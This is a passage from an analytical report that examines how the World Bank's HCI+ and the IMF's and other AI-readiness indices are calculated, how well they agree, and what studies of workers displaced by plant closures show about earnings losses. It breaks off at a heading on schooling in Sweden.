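health = 32.6 × A + 17.3 × N

The maximum is 50.

The education score combines schooling with tertiary education:

education = 12 × years of school × (test score / 625) + 64 × G

Here G is the share of people who complete tertiary education, and the 64 comes from a return of 16% a year over a four-year degree. The World Bank assumes no further benefit once half the population has a degree, so tertiary education adds at most 32 points. Thirteen years of school, including one of pre-school, are worth up to 156 points, so the maximum for education is 188.

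The Human Capital Index Plus assumes that each learning-adjusted year of school raises future earnings by 12%, up from 8% in the original index. The World Bank's review of research found returns of between 9% and 12%, and it chose the top of that range. The World Bank's *Five things you can learn from the new Human Capital Index Plus* calculates that two more years of school in India would raise future earnings by almost 15%. Without the adjustment for test scores, the increase would be 24 points.

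The employment score estimates what people learn at work. For adults aged 25 to 64 it is:

adult employment = T × (3 × W + 1.8 × O − 1.25 × U)

W is the share of adults with a wage job, O is the share in other work (mostly self-employment), and U is the share without work. Each year of wage work adds 3%, each year of other work adds 1.8%, and each year out of work subtracts 1.25% because unused skills fade. T is the average number of years since age 25. It is about 20 in a country where hardly anyone dies before 65, because the average person between 25 and 64 is then about 45.

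If 60% of adults have wage jobs, 20% are self-employed and 20% do not work, the adult score is 20 × (1.80 + 0.36 − 0.25), or about 38 out of a maximum of 60 points.

People aged 18 to 24 can add another 27 points. In each of those seven years, they gain 3.9% for wage work or 2% for other work, and lose 1.25% if they neither work nor study. The total employment score can be negative if too few people work, and the World Bank's *Human capital index plus (HCI+)* gives its range as −30 to 87. São Tomé and Príncipe scores −10.

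Average scores for 2025 differ much more in education than in health:

| Country income group | Health (max. 50) | Education (max. 188) | Employment (max. 87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 | 52 | 25 |
| Lower-middle | 39 | 88 | 26 |
| Upper-middle | 45 | 119 | 40 |
| High | 46 | 152 | 54 |

High-income countries score about 140 points more than low-income countries on the HCI+, and education accounts for 100 of those points. Ranking countries by their HCI+ scores therefore mostly ranks them by education.

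### Viet Nam and South Africa

The World Bank's brief compares Viet Nam with South Africa because the two have similar income per head but very different scores:

| | Health | Education | Employment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam | 42 | 124 | 48 | 214 |
| South Africa | 37 | 81 | 14 | 132 |
| Difference in points | 5 | 43 | 34 | 82 |
| Ratio of expected earnings | 1.05 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 2.3 |

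The 82-point gap means that a Vietnamese child's expected lifetime earnings are roughly 130% higher, because points compound and the ratio is exp(0.82), or about 2.3. The rule that one point equals 1% would give 82%, but it is accurate only for small differences.

Published estimates sometimes overlook compounding. In their article on the index, the World Bank economists write that future earnings in Senegal could rise by around 50% if it matched Rwanda, which scores 48 points more, but 48 points compound to 62%. The RISE Programme's *Effective HCI Requires More Than More of the Same*, a commentary on the 2018 index, makes a bigger mistake of the same kind. It multiplies Morocco's shortfall of 10.44 learning-adjusted years by 8% and concludes that Moroccan children will be 84% less productive than with a full education, but the HCI formula gives 57%.

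The cover of the World Bank's brief incorrectly states that children will forgo 47% of their potential earnings. According to the text inside, they could earn 47% *more* if their countries matched the best performers at similar income levels. A child who could earn $147 but will earn $100 forgoes $47 of her potential $147, or 32%.

Viet Nam and South Africa have similar incomes today, even though their scores imply that one will eventually earn more than twice as much as the other. Today's incomes depend on workers who went to school long ago, and on factory equipment, natural resources and institutions. The forecast, which no one can check for decades, applies to a child who lives her whole life under current conditions, and it assumes that investment in physical capital keeps pace with her skills.

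The comparison is also hard to interpret as a measure of readiness for automation. South Africa's employment score of 14 probably indicates how hard it would be for a displaced worker to find another job, since she would compete with many people who are already unemployed, but the unemployment rate would show that just as well. The education gap concerns today's pupils, who are not yet at risk of losing a job.

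A high score can also reflect national wealth. The World Bank compares each country's score with the score predicted from its GDP per head. Viet Nam scores 30 points above its prediction, South Africa scores 50 points below, and the United States' score of 252 equals its prediction. A researcher testing whether the HCI+ predicts recovery from job displacement could use these differences to control for GDP.

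### Today's children and today's workers

The World Bank deliberately left the current workforce out of the HCI. Its 2018 booklet explains that adults' human capital largely results from decisions made when they were at school, so if the index measured adults, a government that improved its schools would wait decades for its score to rise. *HCI Plus Methodology* (Decerf, D'Souza et al., 2026) gives the same reason for basing the HCI+ on a "counterfactual" population, an imaginary one that has spent its whole life under current conditions.

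They compare this to life expectancy at birth, which statisticians calculate by applying this year's death rates at every age to a newborn baby. The result summarises current health well, but it doesn't forecast when the baby will die, because death rates will change during her life. Similarly, the HCI+ summarises current schools, health and employment. Using it to estimate how many of today's 50-year-olds will cope with losing their jobs is a mistake similar to using life expectancy at birth to estimate how many of them will survive an epidemic.

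Countries can rank differently on the skills of their pupils and of their workers. South Korea's HCI+ education score of 171 is 16 points higher than Finland's, but Finland is among the five countries that lead all three of the OECD's tests of adults, and South Korea is not.

The HCI+ includes employment rates for people aged 18 to 64 and a tertiary completion rate for those in their early thirties. These adult data make it more relevant to the current workforce than the 2018 index, but harder to interpret, because the total combines pupils' schooling with adults' employment.

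Neither index includes vocational qualifications, retraining or tests of adult skills. The World Bank's description of the HCI+ dataset lists "on-the-job learning" among its contents, but the underlying data cover labour force participation, unemployment and wage employment, not whether workers learned anything. If a country retrained every displaced typist as a care assistant, its score would change only if the programme raised the number of people with jobs.

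The World Bank uses wage employment as a sign of a good job because the figures exist for most countries, unlike data on firm size or occupation. The choice also has evidence behind it, since in low- and middle-income countries each extra year of experience raises self-employed workers' earnings by only half as much as wage workers' earnings. But many self-employed people in those countries are small farmers and street traders. In a rich country, the formula also counts a self-employed electrician as learning less each year than an employed data-entry clerk, though the clerk's experience may soon be worth very little.

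The omissions matter less for the World Bank's own purpose. Its documents describe the HCI+ as a measure of how investment in people affects their future productivity, and the World Bank's *From Data to Opportunity* (2026) presents it as a tool for comparing progress and identifying gaps. For a finance minister deciding whether to spend more on nutrition or pre-schools, an index of the next generation is more useful than one of the current workforce. The bank also values the human capital of people alive today in its accounts of national wealth. Those accounts, which include the probability of employment and workers' wages, are a better starting point for studying the next ten years of automation.

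### How layoffs would change the score

Because the HCI+ includes employment, mass layoffs would eventually lower it. If 80% of a country's adults have wage jobs, 20% do not work and T is 20, the adult employment score is 20 × (3 × 0.80 − 1.25 × 0.20), or 43 points. If employers then lay off 5% of all adults and none find new work, the score falls to 20 × (3 × 0.75 − 1.25 × 0.25), or 38.75.

The HCI+ therefore falls by about four points, even though one worker in sixteen has lost her job. The simple utilisation-adjusted HCI would fall by more, about 6%, because it is proportional to employment. Both indices would fall only after the layoffs had happened.

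The HCI+ would change even less if the displaced workers found worse jobs. If they all became self-employed, it would fall by 20 × (3 − 1.8) × 0.05, or 1.2 points. If they all found other wage jobs at half their previous pay, it would not change, even though the displacement loss in the expected-loss formula would be 50% a year.

A weak market for young workers could raise the score. If employers stop hiring some 20-year-olds for wage jobs, and 10% of the age group go to university and graduate instead, the youth employment score falls by 7 × 3.9 × 0.10, or 2.7 points. The 1.25% penalty for being out of work does not apply, because these people are studying. If fewer than half of the population had degrees before, the education score eventually rises by 64 × 0.10, or 6.4 points, so the total rises by 3.7 points.

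That would be correct if the extra graduates earned what graduates earn now. But if they stayed at university because firms had stopped offering entry-level jobs, some may face the same shortage of jobs when they graduate. The index would then have improved because of the problem it is supposed to help governments avoid.

Slow publication adds to the delay. The World Bank has calculated the HCI+ for 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025. About four-fifths of countries have employment figures from the past two years, a higher share than for most other parts of the index. Even these figures arrive too late to give early warning of a change like the one in American entry-level hiring.

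### Assuming that past returns will last

Both indices convert education into productivity using wages that workers earned in the past. This is a problem for any measure that values human capital by its effect on future earnings, an approach Abraham and Mallatt discuss in a survey of measurement methods. Automation makes the problem worse because it may change what each skill is worth.

The World Bank's *A new index to measure a country's human capital*, a set of slides on the HCI+, states that the score is what a child can expect if current levels of health, education and employment persist. The score also assumes that the returns to education persist. If AI halved the return to a degree from 16% to 8% a year, the true contribution of degrees in a country where 40% of people complete tertiary education would fall from about 26 points to 13, but the published score would stay the same until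 the World Bank revised its formula.

A return of 12% could also be too low, if Nelson and Phelps were right that education is worth more when technology changes quickly. Nobody can settle this by studying past wages. The answer may also differ between subjects, but the HCI+ gives a degree in nursing the same value as one in translation.

The penalty for being out of work is also the same for everyone without a job, at 1.25% a year, a rate taken from Dinerstein and colleagues (2022). A displaced worker's real loss depends on whether employers still need her skills. A nurse who spends a year caring for a parent can return to much the same job, but a draughtsman whose firm has replaced him with software might find that most of his experience has suddenly lost its value. The formula also counts every year in work as a gain, whereas Deming and Noray found that engineers' older skills become obsolete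 while the engineers are still employed.

The choice of returns noticeably affects scores even without any change in technology. If the World Bank had assumed a return of 9% per learning-adjusted year instead of 12%, and the education gap between Viet Nam and South Africa came entirely from schools, that gap would shrink from 43 points to 32. A Vietnamese child could then expect to earn 2.0 times as much as a South African child instead of 2.3 times. Viet Nam would still be far ahead, but countries only a few points apart could easily change places.

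Changes to the method also make it hard to compare a country's scores over time. The World Bank converts an HCI+ score to the old scale with exp((score − 325) / 100). Singapore's HCI+ score of 282 converts to 0.65, about a quarter below its 2018 score of 0.868. The score is lower because the new benchmark requires half of the population to have degrees and every adult to have a wage job, not because Singapore's children have lost a quarter of their human capital.

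### Criticism and the World Bank's answers

The RISE Programme, which studies education systems, called the inclusion of learning the real innovation of the 2018 index, but the test scores have also attracted the most criticism. Liu's objections to comparing different tests apply to the HCI+ too, and the higher return means that errors in the scores have a larger effect on the index. In a country where children complete all 13 years of school, each test point adds about a quarter of an HCI+ point. The largest difference Liu reports between computer and paper tests, 0.26 standard deviations, equals about 26 points on the TIMSS scale, or 6.5 HCI+ points, which is more than the gap between the United States and Canada.

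Klees, in his comment on Liu's article, went further and called the rankings "totally invalid". He argued that there is no correct way to convert learning-adjusted schooling into lost income, and that income has little to do with productivity. The World Bank answers the first point by citing several kinds of evidence, including studies of migrants' earnings and a review of natural experiments, which agree reasonably well on a return of 9% to 12%. This is a fair answer for an average across many countries, but it does not show that the same return applies in both Chad and Japan. The second point is harder to answer because nearly all the evidence is on earnings, not productivity.

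Klees also objected that the index undermines the right to education by valuing schooling for what it adds to output. The index also conceals inequality because it uses averages. If half of a country's children receive 12 learning-adjusted years and the other half receive four, the formula gives the same result as if every child received eight. This matters a good deal for automation, since the workers who struggle most may be those whose lack of schooling the average conceals.

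The World Bank partly addresses this by publishing separate scores for men and women. The global averages are about 194 for men and 175 for women. Women score higher in health and education, so the gap comes entirely from employment, and it is largest in South Asia and in the region that includes the Middle East and North Africa. These figures help show where educated women lack jobs, but they depend on the assumption that women who raise children or run a household learn nothing and lose 1.25% of their skills each year.

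The health weights are open to question because they rely on height to connect survival and stunting with earnings. *Measuring human capital* (*The Lancet*, 2018) proposed a more direct approach, which counts the years a person can expect to live between the ages of 20 and 64 and adjusts them for education, learning and functional health. The HCI+ has no direct measure of adult illness. The World Bank replies that illness affects the score indirectly, through deaths, participation and unemployment. This may be enough to compare average productivity, but illness also limits which jobs a displaced worker can take. An office clerk with chronic back pain might manage her present job but be unable to move into care work or construction.

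Old data are a problem mainly in poor countries. Only 55% to 58% of countries have figures from the past two years for learning, stunting or tertiary education, and for 15% to 19% the figures are more than five years old. In sub-Saharan Africa, 13% of countries have learning data less than two years old. The World Bank excludes data older than ten years, fills some gaps with modelled estimates, and asks governments and its own country teams to check the results.

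Outsiders can read the code but cannot yet run it from start to finish to check the calculation. The World Bank's brief describes all the data as public, but *Reproducibility package for Human Capital Index Plus (HCI+) 2025* (Stacy and D'Souza, 2026) lists the main education dataset as forthcoming. Another team at the World Bank has verified that the code produces the published results.

The World Bank also acknowledges that the parts of the index are not independent. Stunted children tend to learn less in school and leave earlier, so better nutrition should raise education as well as health. But the HCI+ adds the health and education scores without accounting for this link. A government that used the World Bank's online simulator to estimate the benefit of reducing stunting would see only the health points, at most 17, and could underestimate the total benefit.

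## National readiness indices and what they have been tested against

The World Bank based the weights in its Human Capital Index on research into how health and schooling affect earnings. Builders of national readiness indices have less research to draw on. These composite indices rescale indicators of education and things like broadband, wage-setting and regulation, then combine them into a single score. It is hard to compare the value of a digital-business law with that of a year of school, so most builders give each part the same weight.

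### Scores for policies

The Economist Intelligence Unit's *The Automation Readiness Index* (2018) scored 25 countries, including the members of the G20. ABB, an engineering company that makes industrial robots, commissioned it. The index has 52 indicators, mostly of government policy on innovation, education and the labour market. The education indicators cover areas such as early-years programmes, technology teaching, career guidance and teacher training. The Unit's staff scored most of the indicators, using public documents and interviews with experts.

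South Korea came first with 91.3, followed by Germany with 89.6 and Singapore with 87.3. The average was 62.1, and Indonesia came last with 33.1. Even the leading countries had few policies specifically for AI or robots, and the Economist Intelligence Unit concluded that no country was really ready. The scores compare governments' progress on their plans, so a new lifelong-learning programme could raise a country's score before it had improved anyone's skills.

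Countries with better policies do not always have better results. South Africa scored 41.0 on the policy index, slightly above Viet Nam's 37.3, but Viet Nam is far ahead on the HCI+. An investor comparing the two workforces' readiness for automation would reach opposite conclusions from the two indices.

### Inside the AI Preparedness Index

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes an index with much wider coverage. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* scores 174 countries from 0 to 1, as of 2023. The score is the simple average of four parts: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour-market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The human-capital part has 11 indicators:

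| Indicator | Compiler | Type of data |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital index | United Nations | Statistics |
| Public spending on education, % of GDP (ten-year average) | World Bank | Statistics |
| Skills of graduates | World Economic Forum | Opinion survey |
| Digital skills of the active population | United Nations | Statistics |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) graduates, % of all graduates (ten-year average) | World Bank | Statistics |
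| Women, % of STEM graduates (ten-year average) | World Bank | Statistics |
| Flexibility of wage-setting | World Economic Forum | Opinion survey |
| Link between pay and productivity | World Economic Forum | Opinion survey |
| Ease of moving for work within the country | World Economic Forum | Opinion survey |
| Retraining and job-matching policies | World Economic Forum | Opinion survey |
| Share of people with social protection | International Labour Organization | Statistics |

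The first indicator, the United Nations Human Capital Index, is easy to confuse with the World Bank index of the same name. The UN index combines mean years of schooling, expected years of schooling, enrolment and adult literacy. It includes no test scores or health data, so a country where children spend 12 years in school and learn little gets full credit for those years.

Four of the five labour-market indicators are based on opinion surveys. A country's retraining score, for example, depends on what people told the World Economic Forum about retraining, not on how many workers retrained or whether they found jobs. The IMF advises readers to treat the index as indicative and not to use it to rank countries.

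The indicators come in different units, so the IMF rescales each one to run from 0 for the lowest country to 1 for the highest:

rescaled value = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose 25% of a country's graduates studied STEM subjects, and the share ranges from 5% to 45% across all countries. The country's rescaled value is (25 − 5) / (45 − 5), or 0.50. If another country then reports 65%, the first country's value drops to 20/60, or 0.33, although its own share is still 25%. The rescaled values of all the other countries also move closer together, so the indicator has less influence on their overall ranking.

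The index applies equal weights at each stage, which leaves individual indicators with very unequal weights overall. Each human-capital indicator counts for 1/11 of one quarter of the index, or 2.3%. The part on regulation and ethics lists only two indicators, so each counts for 12.5%. If a country's value on the United Nations human capital index fell by 0.50, half the distance between the worst and best countries, its overall score would fall by 0.011. A rise of 0.09 in its score for how well people think its laws adapt to digital business would offset this.

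Shin quotes the economist Martin Ravallion's complaint that people who build such indices pay little attention to whether trade-offs like this one are defensible. Ravallion preferred to publish the components separately. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) takes a similar approach to the OECD's newer AI index, which covers 38 countries and has five components, including one for jobs and skills. The paper compares a country's score on each component with that component's median, so a weak result on skills remains visible even if the country has excellent infrastructure.

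Missing data also affect the AI Preparedness Index. A country receives a human-capital score if figures exist for at least a quarter of the indicators, so three of the 11 are enough. Two countries' scores may therefore be based on few of the same indicators.

The IMF also tried principal component analysis, which bases the weights on how strongly the indicators vary together, and got equivalent results. This is some evidence that the scores do not depend heavily on the choice of weights. But if rich countries do better on most of the indicators, almost any weights will put them near the top, whether or not the index measures readiness.

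A more basic problem is that the index measures preparedness to *adopt* AI. In the formula p × L, good broadband and flexible wages may lead firms to automate sooner, which raises p, the probability of displacement. The index also includes retraining and social protection because they may reduce L, the loss to workers who are displaced. A country with excellent broadband and poor social protection can score the same as one with poor broadband and excellent social protection, though a displaced worker would probably much prefer to live in the second.

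### The Skill Readiness Index

*Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a second IMF index that focuses on skills. It combines estimates of how many graduates have new skills, adult literacy and numeracy, and the share of adults who take part in job-related learning. Ireland, Finland and Denmark lead the ranking, the United States is ninth, and Hungary, Italy and Chile are at the bottom.

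The Skill Readiness Index uses adults' test results and the number of adults in training, so it comes closer than the other two indices to measuring the skills today's workers hold, as the first premise of the readiness argument requires. It covers far fewer countries than they do, because many have never taken part in the OECD's survey of adults.

The IMF paper describes the index in two ways. The main text gives it three equally weighted components and 24 countries. The chart of the results shows 23 countries, and its notes list four components, with graduates' computing skills and their other new skills counted separately. The difference can change how countries rank, because graduates' skills make up a third of the score in one version and half in the other. Suppose country A scores 0.9 on both kinds of graduate skills and 0.4 on adult skills and training, while country B scores 0.4 on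 both kinds of graduate skills and 0.7 on adult skills and training. B leads by 0.60 to 0.57 with three components, but A leads by 0.65 to 0.55 with four.

The graduate figures are also an indirect measure of skills. Jaumotte and colleagues analysed nearly 18 million American workers' profiles to estimate how many graduates in each subject have new skills, such as using cloud computing platforms, that were rare or unknown a decade ago. They then assumed that graduates in the same subject have these skills equally often everywhere. A history graduate in Lisbon therefore counts the same as one in Boston, even if they learned different skills.

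Graduate counts also miss workers who earned their degrees abroad. Of the 36 countries in the IMF's wider comparison, Luxembourg has the highest estimated demand for new skills, at 16% of vacancies, but the lowest estimated supply from its own graduates. It meets much of this demand by employing people from abroad.

### Do the indices agree?

If several indices measured the same quality, countries should do about equally well on all of them. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) tested this with five indices: the IMF's, Oxford Insights' index of governments' readiness to use AI, Tortoise Media's index of AI capacity, Stanford's index of AI research and industry, and an OECD index of the digital economy. The average correlation between pairs of indices was only 0.47. Adding two indices of AI governance and responsible AI lowered it to 0.33. The published version (2026) reports the same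 range.

These averages hide large differences. The correlation is 0.93 between the Oxford and IMF indices but 0.05 between the Tortoise and OECD indices. Estonia ranks fifth on the IMF's index and 32nd of 83 on Tortoise's, probably because it has capable digital government but a small AI industry.

The parts of the five indices that deal with education, talent and jobs agree even less than the whole indices do. Their average correlation, calculated from Levy Yeyati's figures, is 0.36. The IMF's human-capital score correlates at 0.78 with Oxford's but only 0.02 with Stanford's education score. A government comparing its workforce with other countries' could therefore get very different results depending on which index it used.

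In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues found strong agreement among five sources: the Oxford and IMF indices, a composite of Stanford's data, the United Nations' e-government index, and broadband subscriptions. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently scores vary together, was 0.93 out of a possible 1.

The statistics themselves explain part of the contrast. Alpha depends on the number of scores, k, as well as on their average correlation, r:

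alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Putting both studies' results into this formula gives:

| | Number of sources | Average correlation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues | 5 | about 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Levy Yeyati, first comparison | 5 | 0.47 | about 0.82 |
| Levy Yeyati, second comparison | 7 | 0.33 | about 0.78 |

An alpha of 0.78 and an average correlation of 0.33 can describe the same data, although the first sounds like good agreement and the second like poor agreement. The real difference between the studies is in their average correlations, 0.73 versus 0.33 to 0.47.

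Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of indices. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues picked several that share components. For example, the United Nations' e-government index and the AI Preparedness Index both include the UN's human capital index and broadband subscriptions. Levy Yeyati chose indices with more varied aims. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) classes the IMF and Oxford indices as measures of AI development and adoption, but classes the Global Index on Responsible AI, one of Levy Yeyati's two additions, as a measure of governance. There is no obvious reason to expect a country that protects people's rights well to have many AI companies.

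The correlation between two indices also depends on which countries are compared. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues compared about 149 countries at all levels of income, while Stanford's index covers only 36 countries and the OECD's 44. Suppose two indices measure a country's general development, each with an unrelated error that has a standard deviation of 8 points. If development has a standard deviation of 20 points across the world, the correlation between the indices is 20² / (20² + 8²), or 0.86. Among rich countries, where the standard deviation of development might be only 5 points, the correlation is 5² / (5² + 8²), or 0.28.

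The two studies are therefore compatible. Readiness indices mostly rank countries in the same order when the difference in preparedness is obvious, as between Finland and Chad. They are less useful for comparing similar countries, such as Finland and Ireland.

### Readiness and national income

Agreement between indices would also mean less if they were all measuring wealth. In Levy Yeyati's analysis, income per head and whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean together explain 43% of the variation in the AI Preparedness Index, 39% in Oxford's index and 3% in Stanford's. Doubling a country's income is associated with a score about five points higher on the AI Preparedness Index when the index is rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

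Shin found a closer relationship between countries' income group and the parts of the AI Preparedness Index that cover infrastructure, innovation and regulation. A combination of these parts had a rank correlation of 0.85 with income group. The figure is not directly comparable with Levy Yeyati's, because Shin left out the human-capital part and multiplied the scores together instead of averaging them all. Shin also cites Brik (2026), which found that readiness indices closely follow both wealth and the quality of government.

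Within every income group, however, countries near the top had values on Shin's combination at least 2.4 times those near the bottom. An index could therefore add information beyond income, but these differences could reflect measurement error as well as readiness.

In the World Bank paper *Beyond the AI Divide*, Mandon (2025) tried to separate readiness from the structure of a country's economy. Mandon predicted each country's AI Preparedness score from its economic complexity, which is higher for countries that export a wide range of sophisticated goods and publish sophisticated research. Countries counted as overperformers if they scored higher than predicted and also beat the average and median scores for their income group.

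The list includes Singapore, Denmark and Japan among rich countries, Malaysia and Kazakhstan among upper-middle-income ones, and Rwanda, Ghana and India among poorer ones. It also includes Indonesia and Viet Nam, despite their taking the bottom two places in the Automation Readiness Index. They may have improved after 2018, but the earlier index also compares their policies with those of much richer countries, while Mandon compares their scores with those expected given their own economies.

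Mandon's method could help a government find countries to learn from by identifying those that score better than predicted. But the paper does not examine job losses, so it does not show whether these countries also do better when workers lose their jobs.

Some of a country's score also seems to depend on conditions decades ago rather than recent policy. Mandon searched 67 historical, political and economic variables for predictors of the 2023 scores, and life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among those that stood out.

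### Exposure also rises with income

Countries with high and low readiness scores are not equally exposed to automation, which makes a high score less reassuring. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index does not measure exposure, although its report quotes a World Bank economist who expected poor farming countries to escape most of the effects of automation for a while.

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) estimates exposure to automation separately for 124 countries. Most researchers give a task the same exposure everywhere, so a country's exposure depends only on its mix of jobs. Garg and colleagues instead used a language model to assess 18,797 tasks from O*NET, the American catalogue of occupations, under each country's conditions. A task counted as exposed if current technology could take over a meaningful share of it there reliably and at a reasonable cost. Checking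 land titles, for example, is easier to automate where registries are digital than where the work depends on knowing people in the local office.

The exposed share of tasks ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China and generally rose with income. In low-income economies, 43% of tasks were exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 7% in high-income economies.

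Income per head and internet use were the best predictors of a country's exposure, followed by years of schooling and government effectiveness. The AI Preparedness Index also includes internet use, schooling and government effectiveness. It therefore gives a country a higher score for some of the characteristics that predict its jobs will be easier to automate. This contradicts the fourth premise of the readiness argument unless the analyst accounts for exposure separately.

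If 20% of tasks are exposed to automation in one country and 50% in another, and displacement is proportional to exposure, workers in the second country are 2.5 times as likely to lose their jobs. Their expected loss is then higher unless displaced workers there each lose at least 60% less than those in the first country.

Poorer countries have a different disadvantage. Garg and colleagues separated technology that replaces workers from technology that makes them more productive, and found that exposed tasks were more often open to replacement in poorer countries than in richer ones. But so few tasks in low-income countries were exposed at all that those technology could only replace made up a smaller share of all tasks there than in high-income countries.

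A language model made these judgements, and when the prompt names South Sudan, its answers may partly reflect what people have written about poor countries. The shares are of tasks on an American list, not of hours worked, so a task that nobody in the country does counts as much as one that millions do. Garg and colleagues found that adding their scores to a prediction model with fixed exposure scores and readiness measures improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 European countries. They did not test whether the scores predict job losses.

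### Testing the scores against outcomes

Shin tested whether parts of the AI Preparedness Index help explain GDP. In 144 countries, population adjusted for the HCI+ explained 84.9% of the variation in total GDP in 2024. Adding the index's infrastructure, innovation and regulation components raised this to 88.2%. When Shin predicted each country's GDP using data from the other 143, adding these components reduced the typical error from a factor of about 2.1 to about 1.9.

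The improvement is much smaller in a stricter test, in which Shin tried to explain GDP per head after accounting for physical capital, such as machinery and buildings. Adding the HCI+ reduced the prediction error by about 11%, and adding the AI scores reduced it by only another 2%.

GDP is a poor test of readiness. A country's GDP in 2024 mostly reflects much earlier investment and institutions, and rich countries can afford better broadband and universities. Shin acknowledges both this problem and the lack of any test over time. Even an index that predicted GDP perfectly could be useless for predicting what happens to a typist whose employer installs new software.

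Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues examined changes over time in the Oxford index and the quality of e-government. In a single year, countries with higher readiness had much better e-government, as expected, since the two measures overlap. But when a country's readiness score rose, its e-government score did not clearly improve the following year. Adopting a first national AI strategy also had only small and uncertain effects.

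This test was not very sensitive. The United Nations publishes its e-government index every two years, and the researchers filled the gaps by carrying old scores forward. In their example, they use readiness in 2022 to predict e-government in 2023, but the 2023 score is the 2022 score repeated. This may partly explain the weak results, so those results are not good evidence that readiness has no effect.

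An example from public health shows why testing readiness indices matters. Before COVID-19, the Global Health Security Index scored countries on how well prepared they were for an epidemic. According to a reassessment that Shin cites, countries with higher scores had more deaths per head early in the pandemic, but the relationship later reversed, so the result of testing the index depended on the period examined.

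The test most relevant to displacement compares regions within Germany. Jaumotte and colleagues studied 96 local labour markets there between 2019 and 2023, using retraining rates from 2011 to 2014. In the quarter of regions with the least retraining, employment fell as employers asked for more new skills. The effect was less negative where more workers had retrained, but the difference was not statistically significant.

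The evidence was clearer for unions. In regions where few workers belonged to unions, new skills raised wages but reduced employment, and stronger unions significantly improved the effect on employment. This raises doubts about the AI Preparedness Index, which gives countries higher scores if individual firms set wages. The IMF concedes in its notes on the index that centralised bargaining might help by encouraging employers to retrain their staff.

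The German study measures total employment, so it does not show whether displaced workers recovered. None of the studies discussed here compares a country's readiness score with later displacement or displaced workers' later earnings. How well these indices predict job loss is therefore unknown.

Such a study would be difficult with the existing indices. If the true correlation between readiness and displacement were 0.4, researchers would need about 47 countries to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. The Automation Readiness Index covers 25 countries and the Skill Readiness Index covers 23. The AI Preparedness Index covers enough countries, but many of them may not have comparable statistics on displaced workers.

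Governments can also raise their scores without improving their workers' prospects. Levy Yeyati calls this "investing for the index" and notes that Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI includes a target of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. If enough governments publish strategies to climb the rankings, a score that was once a useful predictor may stop being one.

### Fewer students in computing

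The United States is a difficult case for readiness indices that count technology graduates. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. If the students who stayed away would otherwise have graduated in computing, the country will have fewer computing graduates within a few years, and its scores on these indices should fall.

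The Skill Readiness Index would change more, because computing graduates list more new skills than graduates in any other subject. If they account for 40% of all graduates with new computing skills, a 12% fall in their number would reduce the total by about 5%. The AI Preparedness Index would hardly change. If computing graduates fell from 5% to 4.4% of all graduates, and the missing students chose subjects outside science and technology, the ten-year average, which is a small part of an indicator with a weight of 2.3%, would fall by 0.06 percentage points in the first year.

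Both changes would count as lower readiness, but the students may be adapting sensibly. Young workers' employment has fallen in the American occupations most exposed to AI. Jaumotte and colleagues found that in places where employers wanted more AI skills, employment in occupations with high exposure and little scope for AI to assist workers was about 3.6% lower after five years. They include some IT specialists among the workers at risk. A student who trains as a nurse instead of a programmer lowers her country's score but may well reduce her own chance of displacement.

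However, American and British job advertisements that ask for new skills offer about 3% higher pay, and more than half of these skills are in information technology. Students who started a degree in 2026 will mostly look for work around 2030, when employers' needs may have changed again. Switching from computing to nursing might make a student safer from AI, but switching to translation probably would not.

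Enrolment figures for a single subject cannot show whether a move away from computing improves readiness. But both IMF indices are based on the assumption that more technology graduates always mean greater readiness, so neither could show such a move as an improvement, even if it were one.

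## Whether education reduces the losses of displaced workers

The readiness argument depends on education helping people who lose a job move to other work. Economists test this by following workers whose employers closed or laid off many staff. In Sweden, workers with less schooling lose more of their earnings, but in an American survey, graduates take the larger pay cuts. Much of this conflict probably arises because the studies measure different kinds of loss.

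### How economists measure the loss

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan pioneered the standard method in 1993. Economists take workers who lost their jobs in plant closures or mass layoffs, match them with similar workers whose employers carried on, and follow both groups for years. For any later year:

displacement loss = (comparison workers' earnings − displaced workers' earnings) / earnings before displacement

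If a Swedish machinist earns 400,000 kronor before her plant closes and 260,000 in the year after, while the earnings of similar machinists elsewhere rise from 400,000 to 412,000, she earns 152,000 kronor less than they do. Her loss is 38% of her earlier earnings.

Closures are a better test of how job loss affects earnings than ordinary layoffs are. A firm that lays off some of its staff may choose the least productive, whose earnings might have fallen behind anyway, whereas everyone loses their job in a closure. But workers who expect a closure can leave early, and those with the best prospects may leave first.

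*The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to about 180,000 Swedes who lost their jobs in 21,000 closures between 1997 and 2014. The workers were aged 24 to 60 and had been at their workplace for at least three years. A workplace counted as closed if it disappeared or lost at least 90% of its staff, unless 30% or more of them moved together to one new workplace, which looks more like a reorganisation. The study matched each displaced worker with three others on dozens of characteristics, including age, schooling, past earnings, industry and local unemployment.

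The average loss was 24% of previous earnings in the year after a closure and still 8% ten years later. About 13% of the displaced workers earned nothing in the first year, compared with 3% of their matches.

The results hardly changed when Athey and colleagues looked only at workplaces with stable staff numbers in the three years before they closed, so workers who left early are unlikely to explain them. The results were also similar when the comparison workers came from workplaces that closed later, which is evidence against the idea that failing workplaces simply employ people with worse prospects.

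Among the tenth of displaced workers with the largest earnings losses, much of the later reduction in the loss came from falling earnings in the comparison group rather than from a recovery in their own earnings.

### Schooling and earnings losses in Sweden

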